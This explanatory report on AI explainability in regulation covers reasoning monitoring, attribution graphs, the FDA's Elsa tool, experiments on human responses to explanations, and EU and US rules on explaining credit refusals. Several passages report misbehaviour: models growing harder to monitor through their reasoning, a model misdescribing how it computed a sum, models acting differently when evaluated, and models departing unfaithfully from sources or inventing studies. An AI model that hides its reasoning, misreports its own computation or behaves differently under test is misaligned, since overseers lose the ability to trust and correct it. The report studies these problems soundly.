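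The other ability is controlling what the reasoning text contains. Models can get better at this through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect indicators, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties overseers rely on to catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

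### Tracing the computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to its output. To draw one, researchers train a more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps. The parts of this network, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph shows which features were active and how strongly each affected the others.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025. In one example, they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was good evidence that the Texas step in the graph was a real part of the computation.

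The researchers also found that the model incorrectly explained how it had added 36 and 59. The graph showed that one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had arrived at 95, the model instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which also gives the right answer.

The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs showed only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. A regulator can't expect the same success rate with an application of hundreds of pages. The regulator would also need access to the model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models do not normally give their customers.

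*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses internal signals only to judge whether reasoning text is faithful, not to explain the whole output. In tests on two open-weight models, its detector was generally more accurate than the alternatives, including those that used only the text. An official could use such a detector to identify explanations she shouldn't rely on, but she would still need to find the real reasons for the output.

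### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, launched a language-model tool called Elsa on 2 June 2025. It had tested the tool with scientific reviewers and released it four weeks early (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*). Elsa was used for support tasks such as writing and summarising reports, so it did not approve or reject drugs. But a reviewer who relies on a summary may miss information that would have changed her decision.

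In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. FDA commissioner Marty Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up.

These replies leave it to reviewers to catch the errors. An invented study is relatively easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing. If Elsa misrepresents a real study, the reviewer has to read the study to notice, which uses up much of the time saved. The point about voluntary use also matters less as more staff use the tool. By December 2025, more than 70 percent of FDA staff were using Elsa, according to the agency's figures in Mendez (2025), *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*.

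That month the FDA also introduced AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for work including pre-market reviews and inspections. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 to all staff and combined more than 40 sources of applications and other data in a platform called HALO. Staff no longer have to upload documents in each session. *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes Walsh on the change: "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data."

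Direct access to the documents should reduce Elsa's need to rely on what it learned in training, and therefore the risk that it invents studies. But when Elsa searches a platform that combines 40 sources, the reviewer has to find out which documents it retrieved and whether it missed any, whereas a reviewer who uploads three documents already knows what the summary is based on.

Elsa 4.0 runs on Google's cloud, and the FDA does not let it train on staff's inputs or companies' submissions, according to Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* (2026). The FDA has also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so the complaints from 2025 don't show how often the current version makes mistakes. The change also makes old outputs harder to investigate. If a company wanted to know why Elsa left a trial out of a 2025 summary, asking the 2026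 version would test a different model.

Makary and Walsh have since left. The journalist Kelly Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still considers AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategist quoted in the article, said it was unclear who now leads and governs the agency's AI work.

### Judging the model by its decisions

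Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, former head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, wants banks and regulators to move from academic analysis of language models to decision-based techniques. These techniques would take advantage of the models' distinctive features.

Language models are distinctive in that anyone who can use one can give it the same case many times and change a single detail in plain words. The food-safety authority could submit the factory report 100 times under the name of a large company and 100 times under the name of a small one. Suppose the model recommends a visit in 45 runs for the large company and 60 for the small one. Chance alone would produce a gap that big in only about one in 30 such comparisons, so the authority would have reason to suspect that the name affects the recommendation.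 It could run this test without the vendor's help and without relying on the model's stated reasons.

This is a strong argument for testing decisions, and it applies even if reasoning text disappears. But the authority will discover only the influences it thinks to test. The result also describes a tendency across 200 runs, so the owner of one small factory can't learn from it whether the name changed the recommendation in her case, since 45 of the 100 runs for the large company also ended in a visit.

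Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Gema and colleagues found that the reasoning text of most of the models they studied seldom referred to being evaluated, but in one condition 14.1 percent of Kimi K2.6's reasoning texts did. The authority also has to repeat its tests whenever a vendor replaces the model.

### What citations can and can't fix

An authority can avoid part of the problem by requiring the model to cite documents that an official can check. If the model recommends a visit and cites a broken refrigerator described on page 4 of the inspector's report, the official can read that page. If she finds the problem there and orders the visit because of it, the refrigerator is the authority's reason, and it can be a good one even if something else led the model to its recommendation.

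The citation does not show that the refrigerator influenced the model. The model may have recommended the visit because of the company's name and then found a defect to mention, as it could for most factories. Every visit would then have a valid reason on file, but the authority would still be treating small companies more harshly.

A real citation also doesn't guarantee that the model has represented the document fairly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled what it calls opposing sources. In 65.1 percent of cases, Claude's reasoning text contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, with faithful reasoning in 81.3 percent of cases. An FDA reviewer has to judge a company's claims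 herself, so she needs an accurate summary of them even when they are weak.

Citations also help only if someone checks them. Suppose a summary has 50 citations, two of which don't support the text. A reviewer who checks five at random has an 81 percent chance of missing both. She would catch both if she checked all 50, but she would still miss a harmful side effect reported in a document the summary never cites, unless she searched the application herself.

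## Can officials and the public judge a decision from its explanation?

An official who has checked every citation must still decide whether the recommendation is right, and a person who receives a decision must decide whether to challenge it. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people a set of decisions, some of them wrong, varying the explanation, and counting how many errors people catch. One large experiment at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority involved 8,860 members of the public. There is much less evidence on supervisors, and it comes from interviews about what they would like to receive.

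### What supervisors want, and what banks think they want

For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 people at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the researchers worked for the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, which is itself a supervisor. The interviews covered models for consumer loans, credit risk and money laundering. The researchers used a list of ten kinds of information an explanation could include, such as the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, and the people accountable for the system. They asked the supervisors which kinds mattered to them, and asked the banks which kinds they thought mattered to supervisors.

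The supervisors wanted all ten kinds for every type of model. The banks completed the list five times, each time including the principles and the process behind a system's design. Only two responses included the reasons for a particular outcome, which is what most people would call an explanation. In the other three, the bank assumed that its supervisor didn't need to know those reasons.

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks think of explainability as a property of the model, whereas supervisors also want to know about the organisation around it, such as who is responsible for data quality. That fits what the interviewees said, but the completed lists partly contradict it, because the banks left out the model's reasons more often than anything except the people involved in building the system.

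The gap may also be smaller than it looks. One of the five responses included all ten kinds of information, and another included nine and part of the tenth. Because the supervisors said yes to everything, their answers don't show which information they would use, or whether it would help them find a fault.

Neither banks nor their supervisors had a fixed standard for explanations. One supervisor judged explanations of money-laundering models case by case. Some banks avoided complex models because they didn't know what their supervisors would accept, while the supervisors waited to see such models in practice before saying what they would allow.

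The banks' own staff received different amounts of explanation. One bank's mortgage model gave each application a traffic-light colour, and the bank kept the details from the staff who saw the colours so that nobody could game the system. In money-laundering work, by contrast, investigators saw which facts had contributed most to a flag. At one bank, they used those facts to decide what to look for in a customer's transactions, while separate quality staff assessed the model. An explanation can therefore be a useful lead even for someone who can't judge the model.

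In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) asked 20 finance professionals to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Once these were met, ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use a system and could defend its results. Cost and speed mattered less but could still stop a project.

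The researchers used the rankings mainly to start a conversation and didn't run statistics on them. This was sensible, because a low rank could mean either that interviewees thought something was unimportant or that they took it for granted, as some did with compliance.

One interviewee had built a credit model that used facts such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He said "the business would not understand it" when he showed SHAP charts to business colleagues who were used to regression coefficients. He had to describe each effect in the charts in words, as a steady rise, a steady fall or something more complicated. Another interviewee described using a language model to do this, which saves work but adds a second explanation that may misrepresent the first.

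The abstract mentions regulators among the interviewees, but the only ones in the list of participants are two "internal regulators", one at an AI vendor and one at an electronic money firm. Nobody on the list worked for a supervisory authority. This matters because banks may misunderstand what supervisors require. Two interviewees at one bank said the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow opaque models in decision-making. But the Dutch supervisors had told Kuiper and colleagues that they did not, in principle, rule out any type of model, although bank capital rules ruled out some types in practice for credit risk.

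### How officials respond to wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch errors, which interviews can't show. The participants were 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. These caseworkers don't decide who gets benefits, but they have to know the rules that officials apply. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

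Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with suggestions averaged 70 percent, and those with the most accurate chatbots averaged 76 percent. But the average doesn't show how caseworkers did when a suggestion was wrong. The results below are for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Chatbot's suggestion | All 35 questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
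|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% correct | 75% correct | 22% correct |
| Right | 73% correct | 85% correct | 68% correct |
| Wrong | 19% correct | 30% correct | 13% correct |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion led about 45 in every 100 caseworkers to get an answer wrong that they would probably have got right on their own. So a chatbot has to be very accurate to be of any help with such questions. If p is the share of its suggestions that are right, it breaks even when

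85.4p + 29.7(1 − p) = 75

which gives p = 0.81. On hard questions the same calculation gives 0.17, so even a poor chatbot would help. The calculation assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally often, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference. There were only four easy questions, so 81 percent is a rough figure. Still, the real chatbot that inspired the study was right on 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions. If it were no better than that on the easy ones, it would barely help caseworkers with them.

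The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, which meant they also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of hard questions correctly.

*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read short descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, an imaginary AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would expect. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the place near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

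Officers trusted the system more when it recommended the place they expected. Without an explanation, their average trust was 5.26 out of 7 for expected recommendations and 4.73 for unexpected ones. The more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, was less of a danger here than the tendency to trust advice that confirms one's own opinion.

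The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the officers were right to be sceptical. An officer who always goes to the highway will miss the robbers who take a back road. A system that can predict those cases would help her most when it disagrees with her, which is also when she trusts it least.

Field evidence also shows that officials don't always defer to automated scores. In Eiermann and Fitzpatrick, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score, partly because they thought the score did not account for the context, though they did not oppose such tools on principle.

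These results may differ because of how much people knew beforehand. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were often unsure of the answer and had little to go on except the suggestion. The police officers and child welfare workers had professional experience and firm opinions. A labour inspector who knows the local building firms is probably more like the police officers, while an official assessing an unfamiliar type of bank may be more like the caseworkers.

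Deference is also harder to measure in a regulator's work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 article, makes this point about human oversight under European law. In its example, a person overseeing a hiring system may have to judge whether it treats candidates fairly. If people disagree about what would have been fair, it is hard to show that the system unduly influenced the overseer. A banking supervisor faces the same difficulty in judging whether an official was right to inspect one bank before another.

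### Do reasons make officials more careful?

Selten and colleagues also tested whether an explanation would change the officers' trust. In half of the experimental groups, the system added a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by the highway. The estimated increase in trust was 0.13 points on the seven-point scale and was not statistically significant. The data would also fit an increase of up to 0.4 points or a slight decrease. Experienced officers would already have known that robbers often flee by the highway.

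Longer explanations can do harm. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment that researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington ran with 228 evaluators. Recommendations without an explanation improved the evaluators' decisions. When the recommendations came with a narrative explanation, the evaluators followed them more often, including the wrong ones, and their decisions did not improve. The reasons language models write are narratives of this kind.

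In a different experiment, explanations did lead people to resist a model. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or people who were not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though it was the most profitable choice.

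When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so participants seem to have preferred not to know about the discrimination. Officials might have a similar motive. If a tax authority judges its staff by how much extra tax they collect, they have little reason to ask why a productive model keeps selecting a certain kind of taxpayer.

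None of these experiments tested supervisors, so the results may not apply to them. The caseworkers in Los Angeles typically spent 37 seconds on a question, whereas a bank examiner may have weeks and can demand more documents. But the examiner may never find out whether she was right, so she has less chance to learn when to trust a model.

A supervisor could cheaply test whether explanations help its own staff. It could take closed cases whose outcome it knows, attach a recommendation to each, and make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose. Half of the staff would also get an explanation for each recommendation. The supervisor would then count how many wrong recommendations each half rejected, and how many right ones. All of the cases would have to come from firms it had inspected, so the results would apply to the kind of case its staff normally see, but not to the firms it overlooks.

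### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Four of the six researchers worked at the FCA, which published the results as a research note, not as official policy. Participants judged five imaginary credit card applications, in random order, as if they were the applicant. For each one, they saw the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to the decision, then chose whether to accept or challenge it. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

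The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations:

- **Available data.** A table of all six facts that the algorithm could use, such as income and late payments, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all of them.
- **Facts used.** Only the facts that the algorithm had considered, with how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application.
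- **Combination.** The facts used, their importance and effect, and also their sources and the averages.
- **Combination and rule.** The same table, followed by the exact rule behind the decision.

In one example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the algorithm accepted anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the past two years, which means anyone who had none of either.

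Two of the five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and the other a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause. In the first, the algorithm used wrong data, and the explanation listed a debt collection account when the applicant's profile had none. In the second, it relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored favourable facts, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

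The table gives the share of correct judgements among people who saw the available data, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Decision | Available data | Facts used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
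| Refusal that relied on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Nearly everyone recognised the correct decisions, whatever explanation they saw. Nearly everyone also spotted the wrong data, and two of the fuller explanations helped slightly. But all three fuller explanations made people worse at noticing the algorithm's faulty reasoning. Only 31 percent of those who saw the exact rule challenged the refusal that ignored an income of £280,000.

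The best group could tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one fairly well, at least with these examples. A participant who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80 percent, almost as much as this group, but 94 percent of the group's members accepted the correct refusal.

The overall scores also depend on the mix of errors. People who saw the facts used were 2 points better at spotting wrong data than people who saw the available data, but on average 8.5 points worse at spotting the two faults in reasoning. If wrong data caused more than about four in five of a lender's wrongful refusals, explaining the facts used would help its applicants catch more errors than showing them the available data. A lender could choose its explanations based on which mistakes it makes most often, if it knows them.

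### Confident but less accurate

People who saw the fuller explanations did not realise that they were doing worse. Among those who saw the available data, 72 percent were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and 62 percent thought they had enough information. In the other groups, the share who were confident was 4 to 6 points higher, and between 74 and 78 percent thought they had enough information.

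People did learn something from the fuller explanations. When asked which fact mattered most to the algorithm, 67 percent of those who saw the available data answered correctly. The other groups, whose explanations gave the answer, did 16 to 18 points better. On a question about the algorithm's role in the decision, only 46 percent of the available-data group answered correctly, and people who saw the rule did 12 points worse.

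A lender that asked its customers whether they liked an explanation would therefore have picked one of the worse explanations. A regulator that surveys firms or its own staff about their explanations could make the same mistake. Belton and colleagues recommend measuring people's decisions as well as their opinions of the explanation.

One of the paper's two hypotheses for the results is that errors stand out more when people have less to read. The algorithm used only a few facts, so the fuller explanations were shorter lists, which made a false debt collection account easier to find. This advantage could disappear if an algorithm used many facts, because the fuller explanations also give more details about each fact.

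The other hypothesis, about the faults in reasoning, is that an explanation of the algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether the lender followed it, instead of asking whether it makes sense. Someone who reads that the lender refuses applicants with a debt collection account, and sees such an account in the profile, may conclude that the decision was sound. This would also explain why people felt more confident, since they had a clear test to apply and the decision passed it.

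The effect of adding the rule supports this second hypothesis. People who saw only the combination challenged the refusal that relied on one fact 71 percent of the time, while people who also saw the rule challenged it 59 percent of the time. For the refusal that ignored relevant facts, the figures were 36 and 31 percent. The rule was the only difference between the two explanations.

But the available data may have worked best for a simpler reason. That table showed the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, which was £43,166 in the published examples. The other tables left out any fact that the algorithm had ignored. Everyone could see the income of £280,000 in the profile, but only the group given the available data could also see that it was more than six times the average. This could explain much of the gap between that group and the others, but not the extra harm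 from the rule. A future experiment could separate the two effects by adding the ignored facts to the fuller explanations and clearly marking them as unused.

### How far the results carry

Belton and colleagues used a simple decision tree, and they warn that their results may be specific to the examples they chose. The tree's rule fitted into a sentence, whereas nobody could write out the rule of a boosted-tree model in a letter to a customer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about readable models than about opaque ones. It suggests that people may miss the faults in a model even when they can read it.

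The experiment had no group without an explanation, because the researchers thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. It therefore compares explanations with one another but can't show whether any of them is better than none. The available data were also a generous baseline, since many refused applicants never receive a table of the facts a lender holds about them, with averages for comparison.

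The applicants were imaginary, and participants had to assume that the profile was correct. A real applicant might not remember every late payment. She would also have a personal interest in the result, and might challenge a refusal even if she thought it was justified.

Two of the three errors are debatable as well. The researchers classified a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. But some people may reasonably believe that a lender can refuse anyone with a recent debt collection account, however much they earn, and the researchers counted that answer as a mistake. Participants could directly check only the refusal based on wrong data.

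### Wrong facts and wrong rules

Belton and colleagues note that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found, in *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability* (2021), that giving people more information could make it harder for them to detect a model's mistakes. This fits the hypothesis that errors stand out more in a shorter list. The hypothesis doesn't explain the results for faults in reasoning, though, because the people who saw the longest list of facts were the best at noticing those.

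Finding the two kinds of error takes different knowledge. An applicant can find a wrong fact just by comparing the explanation with what she knows about herself. To find a wrong rule, she has to know something about what a good rule would be, for example how much a high income reduces the risk of a missed payment. An explanation of the lender's rule doesn't tell her that. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had a similar problem, because they couldn't recognise a wrong suggestion without knowing the eligibility rules.

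Chan's loan officers were an exception because they objected to a rule, but they needed no knowledge of lending to see that penalizing applicants for being women was wrong. An explanation can expose a rule like that if it names the offending fact and the reader is willing to look. It is much less likely to expose a rule that gives a legitimate fact too much weight or leaves one out.

Counterfactual explanations probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the lender would have approved the application if they had been 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but now knows that the lender counts age and can object. A counterfactual would not reveal that the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, because it mentions only changes that would alter the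 outcome, and changing an ignored fact has no effect. The applicant could discover the omission by asking whether twice the income would have changed the decision and learning that it would not.

Some research on this type of explanation has measured trust instead of judgement. In an experiment with 1,005 people, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021) found that explanations offering citizens an alternative way to act produced a limited but real increase in trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* also reports two experiments in which explanations raised trust, though the two papers may describe the same experiments. A police force may want citizens to trust a reliable system, but an explanation that raises trust equally when the system is wrong makes errors harder to catch, as the narrative explanations did with the 228 evaluators.

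Górski argues that people need a justification as well as a technical explanation. A technical explanation tells the applicant that debt collection accounts weighed most heavily in the decision. A justification would also say why the lender is entitled to give them that weight, for instance because applicants with such accounts miss payments far more often, even at high incomes. His argument is legal, and he didn't test it on applicants. But people in the FCA experiment lacked a reason for the rule, which they could have compared with the facts in the profile.

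The experiment ended when participants chose to accept or challenge a decision, but a real applicant would then have to persuade the lender. The letters warned that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a "valid, appropriate reason". An applicant who has found a false debt collection account can ask the credit agency to correct its records and send the lender proof. An applicant who believes the algorithm should have considered her income has only her opinion to set against the lender's model, unless the lender has to tell her more than its rule.

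## What must an affected person be told?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan to buy a used car. The decision comes from a scorecard that gives points for five facts about each applicant and requires a total of 500. She scores 460. Her debt payments take up 35 percent of her income, and her file shows two missed payments that belong to another woman with the same name. Without them, she would have scored 530 and got the loan.

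She can correct the mistake only if she learns that missed payments counted against her. Whether anyone has to tell her depends on where she lives, and in the European Union also on who calculated the score.

### "Meaningful information" in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and public authorities but protects only individuals, so a company that a tax authority selects for audit can't rely on it.

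Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise.

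Under Articles 13 to 15, a person subject to such a decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences for her. The organisation must provide this information when it obtains her data, and again if she asks.

Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this covers, partly because only a recital mentions a right to an explanation. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases. From such an answer, the woman with the mistaken file would learn that payment records matter in general, but not that hers had led the lender to refuse her the loan. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since settled much of the disagreement.

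### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other clients. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

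If the Court had accepted that last point, SCHUFA would not have had to give her an explanation because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have given her one because it generally has only the score.

Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that when a client "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the company that calculates the score has to explain it.

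As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the score. It set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A lender that overrides the score in one out of five cases could argue that it doesn't draw strongly on it, and Article 22 might then not apply to the agency that produced the score.

In the example, suppose a credit agency runs the scorecard and sends the bank only the total of 460. If the bank refuses nearly everyone below 500, the agency has to explain the score to the woman. The same reasoning should apply to a European welfare office that nearly always follows a vendor's score. An official's signature on the letter wouldn't change that if the official always follows the score.

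### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit.

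An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused, although the company had provided nothing further. When the customer sued again, the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

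The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result in her case. Even if the system is complicated, the company must concisely and intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

But a complex formula is not an explanation in this sense, and neither is a detailed description of every step. To see why, suppose the credit agency in the example converts its points into a risk of default:

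risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(points/50 − 7))

This gives about 10 percent for the woman's 460 points and about 5 percent for the required 500. She could check the arithmetic and still not know that her file included someone else's missed payments.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. A letter along these lines would probably meet the standard:

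> You received 460 points, and your bank normally requires 500. We used your payment record, your debts, your income, the time you have lived at your address and the age of your car. Without the two missed payments on your record, you would have had 530 points. If your debt payments had taken up 20 percent of your income instead of 35 percent, you would have had 500.

The ruling doesn't require the agency to list every change that would have helped, so the agency might prefer to mention only the debt, but it would still have to name the payment record as something it used. The woman could then ask for a copy of her data, which the GDPR also entitles her to, and find the two missed payments there.

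That second right also matters because the copy of her data, together with the explanation, gives her much of the information in the table of available data that worked best in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment. The ruling doesn't specifically entitle her to the averages for past applicants, which the table also included.

### Trade secrets

According to the CJEU, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

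This procedure is much better than letting a company judge its own claim to secrecy. An authority can look at the weights in confidence and check whether the explanation matches them, which the applicant can't do. But it is so slow that few people would see it through over a phone contract. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian customer first won her case, and the Viennese court still had to apply the ruling.

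### When a person decides with a model's help

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a decision by a loan officer who considers the score, reads the applicant's payslips and reaches his own conclusion. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover it, because that article applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes them.

Under Article 86 of the Act, an affected person can ask the company or public authority using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment, public benefits, creditworthiness, and the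 pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include motor insurance, so the young driver who has to pay 1,300 can't use Article 86 to ask why.

The wording also requires less than the Court's reading of the GDPR, because an explanation can cover the model's role and the main elements of the decision without saying why the model produced its output. For example, a benefits office could tell a claimant that a model rated the claim as risky, without saying why, that an official then checked the claimant's bank statements, and that the decision was based on an undeclared payment.

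For most consumer loans, Article 86 may add little, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. Article 18(8) requires a lender whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data to give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The word "involves" makes this provision broader than Article 22, since the applicant doesn't have to show that the bank draws strongly on the score. The directive requires member states to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026.

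The woman can therefore ask the bank for an explanation even if a loan officer made the decision. To give her one, the bank will need more from the agency than a total of 460.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the date for listed high-risk uses such as credit and employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Suppliers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement may not apply to it.

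On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But a bank or benefits office could argue that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so no system falls under Article 86 yet. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, people can't be sure of having the right before December 2027.

### The American refusal letter

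In the United States, the lender has to give the reasons. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that used a credit report also has to tell the applicant that the credit agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. This is almost the reverse of the SCHUFA ruling, but it prevents the same gap, because the lender can't send the applicant to an agency that would send her back.

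A lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of its regulation under the Act, gives a lender 30 days to respond to a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

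Unlike the GDPR, the regulation also covers companies that apply for credit. Those with revenues above $1 million have to ask in writing for the reasons.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation, describes how a lender can derive the reasons from a score. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose the bank in the example is American and runs the scorecard itself:

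| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 110 | 120 | 165 |
| Debt relative to income | 90 | 125 | 130 |
| Length of residence | 60 | 75 | 80 |
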